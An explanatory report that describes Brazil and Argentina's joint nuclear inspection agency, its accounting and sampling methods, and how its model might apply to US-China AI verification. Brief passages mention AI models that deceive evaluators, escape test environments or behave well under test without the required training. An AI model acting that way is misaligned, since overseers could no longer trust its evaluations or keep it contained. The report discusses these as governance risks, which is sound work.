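# Brazil and Argentina's mutual nuclear inspections as a model for the United States and China on AI

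## The agency and the question it raises for AI

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC, from its Spanish and Portuguese initials) is a body through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. The two governments founded it in July 1991 and share its budget equally. The agency, based in Rio de Janeiro, sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones to check that nuclear material in both countries stays in peaceful use. It works alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes worldwide. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, calls it the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency. In the classification by Marzo (2025), who has served as ABACC's secretary, the most similar body is Euratom, which runs a multinational system for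 27 European countries.

Brazil and Argentina were unlikely candidates for mutual inspections. Both had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each had also secretly built a plant to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel at low levels and bomb material at high levels, so a neighbor's secret plant was a reason for alarm. The Loop's *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* describes foreign fears in the 1970s and early 1980s that the two countries would start a nuclear arms race in the region.

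It is harder to say how close either government came to wanting a bomb. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* counts both among the states with active weapons programmes. Dunlap writes more cautiously that outside experts worried about the possibility, and that the two countries' 1980 cooperation agreement contained no promise to renounce the option of building a bomb. He also adopts a description of them as "rivals rather than mortal enemies", which is relevant when applying their example to the United States and China.

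Most of the dates below come from the profile of ABACC by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. The detail for 1990 comes from Nuclear Engineering International, and the last entry comes from Dunlap.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987–88 | Brazilian officials visit the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Argentine officials visit the Brazilian one at Aramar |
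| November 1990 | The two governments announce a common system of nuclear accounting and control |
| 18 July 1991 | They sign the bilateral agreement that creates ABACC |
| 13 December 1991 | Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA sign the Quadripartite Agreement |
| 4 March 1994 | The Quadripartite Agreement enters into force |
| Later in the 1990s | Both countries join the NPT |

In the July agreement, both governments agreed to use their nuclear material and facilities exclusively for peaceful purposes and to keep nuclear weapons off their territory. ABACC's job was to run the Common System, the shared rules of nuclear accounting and control. The December agreement brought in the IAEA and kept the two-country system. Its preamble, printed in ABACC's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, begins with the July agreement and the Common System. The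 IAEA verifies the results of that system, partly through its own measurements, and ABACC and the IAEA each draw their own conclusions.

### Measuring a model and checking a promise

Safeguards are the records, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections an agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A plant's operator declares how much material it holds and where. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material and compare their results with the declaration.

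Suppose a fuel plant declares that it is storing 500 kilograms of uranium, and an inspector weighs the material and finds 500 kilograms. Verification means checking whether a party is keeping a stated commitment. The inspector's measurement is part of verification only because it can be compared with the plant's declaration and because the government has promised to use all its nuclear material peacefully. If the scale had shown 480 kilograms, a visitor who did not know the declared figure could not have detected the 20-kilogram shortfall.

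An AI evaluation is like the reading on the scale. It tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether it can break into a computer network, usefully help someone make a biological weapon, or deceive its users. The bodies that run these tests are called evaluators, and the US government's is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose of the AI safety institutes that many governments have set up as measuring risks from advanced AI, improving the science of evaluation, sharing research and working towards a common understanding of the dangers. It does not list checking whether a foreign government has kept its word. An evaluator may also lack the power to act on what it finds. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single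 institution in the United States is clearly responsible for model evaluation or decisions about release.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives a sample rule that shows how far apart the two activities are. Developers would have to stop training a large model once its offensive cyber capabilities reached a set level on an objective benchmark. An evaluator could run the benchmark, but the score alone would not show a rival government that the rule was being obeyed. That government would also need to know that the tested model was the one in training and not a weaker version, that training stopped when the score came in and did not restart later, and that no other laboratory in the country had a similar run under way.

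Baker's second sample rule would require developers of large models for autonomous weapons to include certain measures in training to reduce unintended behaviour, such as practice against inputs designed to fool the model. Testing the finished model would help even less with this rule, because a model might behave well under test without having had that training. To check compliance, an inspector would want evidence of how the developer trained the model.

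Nuclear inspectors have such troubles too. The IAEA's older system concentrated on the sites that states declared, and Baker reports that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes concerned all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. Measuring the material at a declared site does not reveal whether the state has another site. But an inspector at a declared site at least starts with a quantity of material to check and a promise from the state.

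Argentina and Brazil had bound themselves not to make, test or acquire nuclear weapons, so their inspectors had a commitment to verify. The United States and China have no such commitment on AI. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that their leaders agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but a dialogue does not limit how either country develops the technology. Their evaluators could still compare test methods, or even run the same tests on each other's models, and both sides might learn from it. This scientific cooperation would start to resemble ABACC only once the two countries had made a commitment that the tests could be used to verify.

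### Before a universal agency, or instead of one

The United States and China are the natural pair to consider because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts it, they are the two countries building the world's most advanced AI systems and are also rival superpowers. Under a bilateral arrangement, they would examine each other's AI development. A universal agency would be an AI inspection body open to all states, modeled on the IAEA. ABACC raises two separate questions: whether a bilateral arrangement could come before a universal agency, and whether it could make such an agency unnecessary.

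Someone who thinks a two-country agency should come before a universal one may still want the universal agency, and may value the two-country start chiefly as a way of getting there. ABACC is a less exact precedent for that order than it looks, because the IAEA was founded in 1957, 34 years before Argentina and Brazil founded their own agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which argues that inspections of data centres are a long-term goal, notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s. The Argentine and Brazilian specialists who met every month in the 1980s to design the Common System therefore had something to copy. Dunlap, who interviewed two of ABACC's directors in 2014, reports that the result was described as "a sort of mini-IAEA".

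Brazil and Argentina opened their plants to each other before they opened all of them to the IAEA, which is a precedent for starting with two countries. But a universal agency already existed, and they invited it in five months later. The United States and China would have no AI agency to imitate or invite. This may make a two-country start harder, since they would have to write the rules from scratch. It may also make one more valuable, since a later agency could adopt those rules.

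Whether a bilateral arrangement could make a universal agency unnecessary depends on who needs reassurance. If the danger comes from two countries, and mainly from what each suspects of the other, an arrangement between the two might be enough. It would not be enough if other governments want assurance of their own, or if other countries start to build equally powerful systems. ABACC's history doesn't test this, because Argentina and Brazil never asked the rest of the world to rely on ABACC alone. ABACC began inspecting in 1991–92, according to the timeline in its *Messages from the Secretaries*, about two years before the Quadripartite Agreement took effect in March 1994. But the four parties had already signed that agreement in December 1991, so everyone could expect the IAEA to become involved. The IAEA is also the body that would refer a breach to the United Nations Security Council.

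People who propose a universal AI agency disagree about the roles the United States and China should have in it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency under the United Nations. The plan calls for the two countries to begin negotiations immediately so that the agency could open by 2028. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, backed a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* presents an agency of American allies without China as more likely, given the general antagonism between the two powers, Chinese objections to American chip export controls, and American fears of espionage.

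Under Robinson's plan, Washington and Beijing would be the first to negotiate, but their inspectors would not enter each other's laboratories until the universal agency existed, and perhaps not even then. The version with only allies would exclude one of the two countries, and an arrangement modelled on ABACC would need both.

### The comparison in print

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a proposal for an AI version of ABACC that works out who would inspect, what they would look at, whom they would report to and how other states would join. The broadest evidence for this gap is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which surveys 43 works that draw explicitly on nuclear history for lessons about AI. These works often take the IAEA as their model. They also discuss the NPT, the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the Baruch Plan, the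 failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The survey does not mention ABACC, though Hatz searched only for works in English and could have missed a Brazilian or Argentine study.

The studies that examine inspection most closely follow the same pattern. Wasil and colleagues chose five cases, including the IAEA and the body that inspects for chemical weapons. They also chose the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection body, and the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals. Baker examines non-proliferation treaties, American-Russian arms limits and bans on nuclear tests. His references include the Quadripartite Agreement, but ABACC is not one of his cases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on how states might control the chips that AI needs, draws its lessons from the IAEA and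 the chemical weapons body.

START is generally this literature's example of two rivals inspecting each other. Under START, each country sent its own national inspectors to the other's sites, and a commission of officials from both sides resolved disputes by consensus. ABACC instead has a joint secretariat, and its inspectors work for that secretariat while on a mission, even though their usual employers are in the nuclear sector at home. START's purpose was also different, since it limited weapons that both sides kept, whereas Argentina and Brazil gave up the option of having any. The United States and China both build advanced AI and intend to continue, so in this respect their situation is closer to START's.

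Some proposals contain part of what a two-country agency would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, comes closest. It would have the United States and China each assess compliance independently, with no joint inspectorate. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would have the two countries record harmful events that occur after developers put a system into use, so that others could spot patterns and make corrections. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to discuss the risk of losing control of advanced models, but told readers not to expect a treaty.

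Writers on ABACC have been more willing to apply its model elsewhere. Dunlap considers the Korean peninsula, the Middle East, and India and Pakistan. CEBRI's *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, from a Brazilian institute of international relations, looks to ABACC for lessons outside the nuclear field, on lithium and niobium. But VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, from a German research group, reports that some experts are hesitant about reproducing the institution elsewhere.

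Hatz finds that nuclear history is useful to writers on AI even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts, shows what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Inspectors can weigh uranium but not an AI model, so ABACC's rules cannot be copied directly, but on her view writers can learn from that difference and need not abandon the comparison. Even within the nuclear field, ABACC's own directors disagreed about whether its model would work elsewhere. When Dunlap interviewed them, Orpet Peixoto of Brazil thought that parts of the system could work in the Middle East, while Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina doubted that the model would take hold outside the two countries.

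## How Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check each other

In an ABACC inspection, inspectors from the other country compare a plant's records with the nuclear material it holds, much as auditors check a company's books against its stock. The Common System applies this method to all nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil, including material at sites in the Brazilian navy's nuclear propulsion programme. According to Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, the main technical aim of safeguards is to detect in time any diversion of a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one explosive device. The risk of early detection should also deter diversion.

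In 2021 the system covered 75 facilities, 50 of them in Argentina and 25 in Brazil. ABACC's *Relatório Anual 2021* (2021) lists five enrichment plants, eight power reactors, 11 plants that convert uranium or make fuel, and 13 research reactors and similar assemblies. The other 38 were mostly laboratories and storage sites. A few of the 75 were still under construction.

The full procedures of the Quadripartite Agreement (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991) apply only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel. They end when a reactor has consumed the material or when nobody could practicably recover it. Special procedures replace them while a government uses nuclear material to power a vessel, such as a submarine. The government must first declare the activity to the IAEA through ABACC and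 make clear that the material will not go into explosives.

### Declaring the material

Suppose that Argentine inspectors are going to visit a Brazilian plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. The example is imaginary, but the steps are the usual ones. Before anyone can check the plant's records, the operator has to describe what the plant makes, where it stores uranium, and how the uranium moves through the building. Inspectors then visit to see whether the building matches the description. ABACC made 62 visits of this kind in 2021. Its planning staff design a separate inspection procedure for each facility.

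The description also defines the area that each set of accounts covers. This material balance area is a zone, such as a plant or part of one, for which the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator takes these measurements at what the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* calls key measurement points, such as a scale at the loading bay. Without these boundaries, an operator could explain any shortage in one room by saying that the uranium was in the next.

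From then on, the operator records every receipt and shipment. The national authority sends ABACC reports on changes in the stock, lists of what the operator found at each stocktaking, and a balance for the period. ABACC processed 509 accounting reports in 2021. It catches some errors before any inspector travels, because the system covers both ends of a transfer between the two countries. If an Argentine plant reports sending 40 kilograms of uranium to a Brazilian plant that reports receiving 38, ABACC's accountants in Rio de Janeiro can see the mismatch.

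### The visit

ABACC's secretariat chooses inspectors for each mission from a list of people the two governments have nominated, and it sends Argentines to inspect Brazilian plants. These inspectors have regular jobs in the Argentine nuclear industry, so they know the technology of the plant they are visiting in detail, while an IAEA inspector may not. Fernández Moreno, one of the two directors whom Dunlap interviewed, thought this advantage was important. ABACC also trains the inspectors itself, and in 2021 it held a general course and another on the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants.

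Operators know about most inspections in advance. According to Marzo, ABACC has carried out more than 3,500 inspections since it was founded, more than 350 of them unannounced. It also inspects both countries' conversion and fuel plants at short notice. Surprise is useful because an operator who had removed uranium and knew the date of the next visit could borrow some from another site to hide the shortage.

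At the plant, the inspectors first audit the records by comparing the operator's ledgers with the reports ABACC has received and looking for discrepancies. ABACC wrote software for this audit and uses it jointly with the IAEA. Its inspectors carried out 88 audits in 2021. An operator who has stolen uranium can still keep consistent books, so the inspectors must also measure some of the material themselves.

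Inspectors start by counting containers and checking their labels against the list. They then measure a selection. The quickest method is a non-destructive test, in which an instrument reads the radiation that comes through the wall of a closed container. Weighing takes longer. The most precise method is to send a small sample to a laboratory, which measures how much uranium it contains and what share of that is uranium-235. Inspectors use the more demanding methods less often. Over 107 inspections in 2021, they carried out 1,545 non-destructive tests and 169 weighings, and took 38 samples of nuclear material. That is about 14 tests per inspection and about one sample for every three inspections.

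The inspectors need all of these methods because an operator could cheat in different ways. A radiation reading should expose a drum that someone has emptied and filled with sand, but it may miss one that is a few per cent short, which a scale would catch. If an operator takes a tiny fraction from every batch and adjusts the records, only laboratory analysis may be able to detect the difference.

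Inspectors don't measure every container, and the Quadripartite Agreement expressly provides for random sampling. The arithmetic shows how much they can learn from a selection. Suppose the plant keeps its uranium in 100 drums and the operator has secretly emptied five. If the inspectors test 20 drums at random, the chance that they miss all five empty ones is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32,

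so they have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they test 45 drums, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. The operator has to be unable to predict which drums they will choose, and a thief who needs a large amount has to empty many drums, which makes detection more likely.

Inspectors also take environmental samples (34 in 2021), which laboratories search for uranium particles. A plant that has declared only low-enriched uranium should not contain particles of highly enriched uranium, so finding even one can give inspectors reason to investigate when the plant's weights and records show no discrepancy.

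Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. They put seals on containers and equipment that should stay closed. A seal does not keep anyone out, but it shows whether the container or equipment has been opened. Cameras record places where material might move. ABACC used 1,043 seals and 44 cameras in 2021. Some of its surveillance equipment sends headquarters a signal showing whether it is working, so staff can discover a fault before the next inspection. If a seal is intact and the footage shows nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement of the container and spend their time elsewhere.

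ABACC cannot afford its own laboratory, so it sends samples to existing ones in the two countries. A sample from a Brazilian plant may be analyzed in Argentina, and one from an Argentine plant in Brazil, so the inspected country need not be the one that produces the result.

Sampling can be difficult in enrichment plants, where the uranium is in a corrosive gas, uranium hexafluoride. ABACC developed a way to collect samples on small pellets of alumina. Laboratories in Argentina, Brazil, Europe and the United States helped validate the method, and ASTM International, an American standards body, certified it in 2019.

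### Two kilograms missing

Once the measurements are in, ABACC can calculate the material balance. The calculation is the same as for any warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose the imaginary plant began the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, received 200 and shipped 180. Its books should then show 1,020 kilograms. At the stocktaking the measured stock is 1,018 kilograms:

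1,000 + 200 − 180 − 1,018 = 2 kg

Two kilograms are unaccounted for, but not necessarily stolen. Every scale and instrument has some error, and a little uranium sticks to pipes and filters. A plant whose balance was always exactly zero would be more suspicious than one whose balance was sometimes a little over and sometimes a little under.

The evaluator must judge whether measurement error can explain the 2-kilogram discrepancy. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives the standard error expected in closing a balance at different kinds of plant. For uranium fuel fabrication, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results scatter, is 0.3 per cent, or 3 kilograms on roughly 1,000 kilograms. With this error, a plant from which nothing had been diverted would show a discrepancy of 2 kilograms or more, in either direction, in about half of its balances, so the result in the example is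 ordinary.

If inspectors query every shortage above 4.9 kilograms, or 1.645 standard deviations, then about one time in 20 they will query a plant that has lost nothing. A real loss would have to be about 9.9 kilograms, or 3.29 standard deviations, to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering a query. Smaller thefts are less likely to be detected from the balance alone.

Whether a loss of that size matters depends on the material. The IAEA's official significant quantities are as follows.

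| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

If the plant's fuel is 4 per cent uranium-235, the missing 2 kilograms contain 80 grams of it, about a thousandth of a significant quantity. A significant quantity would be 1,875 kilograms of this uranium, more than the plant holds, so a thief would have to collect material from several plants, or over several years, and would then need somewhere to enrich it.

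The same 2 kilograms would be more serious in a different plant. It would be about 7 per cent of a significant quantity if it were uranium enriched to 90 per cent, and a quarter if it were plutonium. Plutonium is also harder to account for. The IAEA's standard error for plutonium fuel fabrication is 0.5 per cent, so in a plant holding 1,000 kilograms, inspectors could reliably detect a loss from the balance only if it were at least about 16 kilograms, or two significant quantities. Better arithmetic can't lower that threshold, so they have to take stock more often and rely more on seals and cameras. The Quadripartite Agreement allows for the difference between materials by concentrating checks on the stages of production that involve material from which someone could readily make a weapon, and reducing them elsewhere.

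Evaluators can also look at several balances together. Random errors should fall on both sides of zero, so ten successive balances each 2 kilograms short would need an explanation even if no single one did. The cause might be theft or a scale that reads slightly low.

Another weakness of the balance is that most of its figures come from the operator. An operator who removed 50 kilograms could produce a perfect balance by entering a false closing stock. Inspectors guard against this by testing randomly chosen drums themselves, which shows whether the declared uranium exists. They still need the balance to show whether the declared stock is as large as it should be.

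### The people and the money

A four-member commission, with two members from each country, heads the small institution behind these inspections. When Dunlap wrote in 2022, each government had appointed one official from its foreign ministry and one from a nuclear body, so the commission included both people who would have to deal with the politics of a bad result and people who could understand the measurements.

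The secretariat runs the system from day to day. It has 12 professionals, six from each country, and ten administrative and support staff. The posts of secretary and deputy secretary alternate between the two countries every year. An Argentine and a Brazilian official share responsibility for each of the four technical areas (accounting, operations, technical support, and planning and evaluation), so neither country's staff handle the accounts or choose the inspections alone.

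ABACC's annual budget is about $5 million, which the two countries split equally. It can operate on so little partly because it borrows its inspectors. In 2021 it could call on 46 Argentines and 51 Brazilians. According to Marzo, three or four are on mission on an average day.

The table gives ABACC's workload for 2020 (from Dunlap) and for 2021 and 2025 (from ABACC). A dash means the source gives no figure.

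| | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | – | 75 | 75 |
| Inspections | 114 | 107 | 119 |
| Visits to check plant design | 70 | 62 | – |
| Inspector-days | 889 | 1,136 | – |
| Non-destructive tests | 650 | 1,545 | – |
| Weighings | 177 | 169 | – |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 38 | 45 |
| Cameras | – | 44 | 45 |
| Inspectors available | – | 97 | 98 |
| Significant quantities | – | 4,226 | 4,780 |

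An inspector-day is one day's work by one inspector. The 2021 figure includes preparation and follow-up as well as time at the plants. ABACC reports that it still completed its whole inspection plan in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The stock of nuclear material grew by about 13 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while the number of facilities and inspectors hardly changed. The total of 4,780 significant quantities includes natural uranium, low-enriched uranium and the plutonium inside used reactor fuel. These would all need further processing before anyone could make a weapon, so the total does not mean that the two countries have material ready for 4,780 bombs.

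Inspectors also spend more effort on some sites than on others. In Brazil, they spent the most in 2021 on power reactors, followed by enrichment plants. The reactors needed more work because the operator of the Angra plant was moving used fuel from one of its reactors into dry storage, and inspectors had to monitor the transfer. In Argentina, inspectors spent most of their time on power reactors and on the plants that convert uranium and make fuel.

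### Why the national commissions do not inspect each other directly

Brazil and Argentina each already had a nuclear energy commission with its own experts, and the original plan was for each commission to inspect the other country's plants. In late 1990 the two presidents announced that they wanted a new organisation to run the Common System instead, which surprised the scientists who were drafting it. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of the negotiations, traces this change of plan through a 2015 interview with Marzo.

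The reason was that a problem found by one country's inspectors could have become a dispute between the two governments. If an inspector working for Argentina's nuclear commission had found 50 kilograms of uranium missing from a Brazilian plant, Argentina's government would have had to accuse Brazil or keep quiet about a possible breach. Brazil could have dismissed the finding as a hostile act by a rival. Even an innocent bookkeeping error could have caused a diplomatic quarrel before anyone had reweighed the uranium.

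An Argentine inspector who measures a shortage of nuclear material at a Brazilian plant reports it to the secretariat of ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency, where Brazilians hold half of the professional posts. Brazilian and Argentine officials can examine the measurement together and ask for another one. If the shortage is still there, it is harder for Brazil to reject the finding because Brazil helps to run and pay for the agency. The two governments do not have to confront each other until their own staff have checked the result.

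The founders also considered a single regional organisation modelled on Euratom, but the two governments hesitated to create one. ABACC was a compromise that kept the national commissions, which nominate and train the inspectors. The history takes its title from a Brazilian comparison of ABACC to cotton between two crystals, in which one crystal was the two countries together and the other was the IAEA.

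The United States and China would face the same choice between having inspectors work for their own governments and having them work for a joint secretariat. If American evaluators visited a Chinese laboratory on behalf of CAISI and reported an anomaly, their report would be an accusation by the US government, even if they didn't intend it as one. If they reported to a joint secretariat instead, both governments could check whether the problem was real before either had to respond in public.

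That protection may also let officials from the country under suspicion delay a finding or argue it away, because a body in which each country holds half of the seats can't easily outvote either of them. ABACC's founders accepted this risk when relations were improving and neither government seemed to want a confrontation. The risk would be more serious between two governments that expected each other to cheat. For ABACC, the IAEA reduces the risk by drawing its own conclusions.

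### From an anomaly to a breach

Most anomalies in nuclear accounting have ordinary causes, such as a mistyped weight, a scale that needs adjusting, or uranium that has collected in a pipe. Inspectors therefore start by asking the operator, rechecking the records and repeating the measurement. They can also look at the seals and camera footage for signs that somebody moved the material.

Under the 1991 treaty, the secretariat must inform the commission immediately if the evaluation of an inspection reveals a discrepancy in a country's records. The commission then tells that country's government, which must correct the discrepancy. If the commission concludes that a country has failed to comply with the treaty, it must inform both governments.

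The treaty thus distinguishes accounting problems from non-compliance. The evaluators might handle a missing 2 kilograms themselves, and a missing 50 kilograms might be resolved by correcting the ledger. The two states take up a case only if it involves non-compliance, and by then several people from both countries should have examined the evidence.

If one country commits a serious breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. The country that does so must then notify the Secretary-General of the United Nations and the head of the Organization of American States. The clause contains no fine or other penalty.

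A country that ended the treaty in response to cheating would lose its inspectors' access just when it had most reason to want it, though a partial suspension would avoid some of that loss. The main consequence for the country that cheated would be that its neighbour was no longer bound by its promise under the treaty not to build nuclear weapons. The notification would also tell the rest of the world why. That freedom was considerable in 1991, but both countries have since joined the NPT, and leaving the bilateral treaty would no longer release either of them from the obligation to remain without nuclear weapons. The Quadripartite Agreement provides another way to respond to cheating by letting the IAEA's board demand urgent action from ABACC or from either government.

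Neither country has used the breach clause. ABACC's *Annual Report* (2017), which covers 2015, records no indication of diversion or of non-compliance with either agreement, and the report for 2021 concludes that both countries kept all the terms of the bilateral treaty. ABACC's record is therefore good evidence that two neighbours can run routine inspections for decades, but much weaker evidence of what a commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians would do if inspectors caught one of their governments cheating.

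## The American and Chinese evaluators, and what their governments have agreed

ABACC could draw on the nuclear energy commissions that Argentina and Brazil already had. Neither the United States nor China has a single body of that kind for AI. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who know how to test an advanced model usually have no power over its developer, while the agencies with more power often lack that expertise.

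The table lists the main candidates for sending or receiving inspectors. It is based on a mid-2026 account by Asia Society and, for Chinese regulators, an Indian Express interview with Poe Zhao, an analyst of China's technology industry.

| Body | What it tests or checks | Can it compel a developer to give access? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Capabilities of advanced models from five large developers | No |
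| National security agencies, under the June 2026 order (US) | Cyber capabilities, against a classified benchmark | No |
| National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories (US) | Nuclear and radiological risks from Anthropic's models | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security of generative AI services, including training data and algorithms | Yes, if the company serves the public in mainland China |
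| State-linked laboratories (China) | Advanced models, at several institutions | No known power |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Nothing itself, though some members test models | No |

### The American agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious American body to send inspectors. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have made voluntary agreements that let CAISI evaluate their models, but it cannot license a model or delay its release.

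CAISI's standing within the government is also uncertain. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he took the job, because he had worked for Anthropic, a company in dispute with the administration. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluation reports while the government implemented a new executive order. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models, which Asia Society says are sometimes politicized, make it a more awkward partner for Beijing.

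The June order created a classified process for evaluating what advanced models can do in cyberspace. National security agencies, in coordination with CAISI, set a benchmark for skills such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and use it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". They ask the developers of covered models for up to 30 days' access before release, which developers may refuse. Most of a model's training would normally be over by the time this testing began.

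The agencies keep the benchmark secret because a published threshold could reveal what American cyber forces can do. This secrecy would be a problem for any agreement with China. If the two countries promised not to release models above a certain level of cyber skill, American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts that a model had stayed below the level, but they could not show them the test. The two sides would need another benchmark that both could see.

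Among the security agencies, the National Security Agency has the most bureaucratic influence, and Asia Society expects it to insist on a major role in assessing models. It is poorly suited to sending inspectors abroad, because Chinese officials would have good reason to treat an intelligence agency's staff as spies. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June order and sought to lead the government's work on advanced models, although its staff specialise in defending networks. Trump had replaced the office's director by 20 November, after a series of technology outages, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

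The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has done classified testing the longest. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see how they might help someone seeking a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society thinks such weapons may be one of the easier subjects for early exchanges with China, because neither country wants third parties to acquire them.

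Export law does let the US government restrict who may use a model. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department invoked export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because it was concerned that foreign adversaries and other groups might get around the model's safeguards. A similar ban would also cover Chinese inspectors, so Washington would have to exempt them before they could use the model.

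### The Chinese agencies and laboratories

The Cyberspace Administration of China has some of the legal power that CAISI lacks. It regulates online content, data and algorithms, and companies must generally go through its filing and registration system before offering a generative AI service to the public. It also requires security assessments from developers of large language models, and works on these assessments with technical bodies such as the national cyber emergency centre.

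The Cyberspace Administration of China also controls information, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. An assessment of what a chatbot might tell users about politics may not show whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, so American evaluators could not rely on a Chinese approval to rule out such dangers.

Other ministries have authority over parts of the problem. The Ministry of Public Security enforces rules on network security, the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence risks, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology works on technical standards. The Foreign Ministry represents China in talks on AI but lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct the others. It could not keep a promise to give American inspectors access to a laboratory unless more powerful institutions agreed.

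China's testing expertise is mostly in research institutions. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an organisation that links Chinese and Western safety researchers, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has relevant expertise, but it would be an awkward partner for American evaluators because the US government put it on the Entity List in 2025, a register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions.

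Both institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, unveiled in February 2025. The association is sometimes named alongside CAISI in discussions of possible partners, but it is a network of existing institutions and does not test models. Chinese testers do not appear to work as closely with developers as CAISI does, or to have a comparable arrangement for testing models under classified conditions.

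If the United States named CAISI to represent it in a bilateral arrangement, China would have no exact equivalent. The association could provide contacts, the Shanghai laboratory could provide testers and the Cyberspace Administration could provide legal authority. Asia Society hopes that the dialogue between the two governments will push China to concentrate its testing in fewer, more powerful institutions. American officials, including those at CAISI, had not yet engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers.

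In both countries, small teams at the companies that build advanced models have much of the deepest knowledge of them. ABACC borrows inspectors from industry, but doing the same for AI could mean sending an engineer from an American company into a Chinese competitor's laboratory. A government that wanted to avoid this would have to train more inspectors of its own.

### Access while a model is in training

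Developers can use a model long before they sell it, so an inspector who arrives just before release may be too late. If a laboratory trains a model for six months and uses it internally for another six before offering it to the public, that inspector would arrive after nearly six months of internal use.

In China, most of the binding rules would apply once a company prepared to offer its model to the public. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, regulators could then inspect how the company had trained the model, including the training data, the labels people had added to the data, and the algorithms. But a company that kept the model for internal use might never come under these rules. Zhao adds that publishing only a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it, may not clearly count as providing a public service either.

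Chinese officials have noticed the dangers that can arise earlier. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, warns about models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access.

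In the United States, the agencies under the June order might see the imaginary model in the 30 days before its release, if the company agreed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed more continuous evaluation, in which an independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory with the same access as an employee, follow the training, and test whether the model had reached specified dangerous capabilities. If it had, the laboratory would have to pass a checkpoint.

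Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Neither company is legally required to do so. Chinese officials may doubt the purpose of Amodei's wider plan, because it combines slower development with blocking chip sales to China and preserving the American lead.

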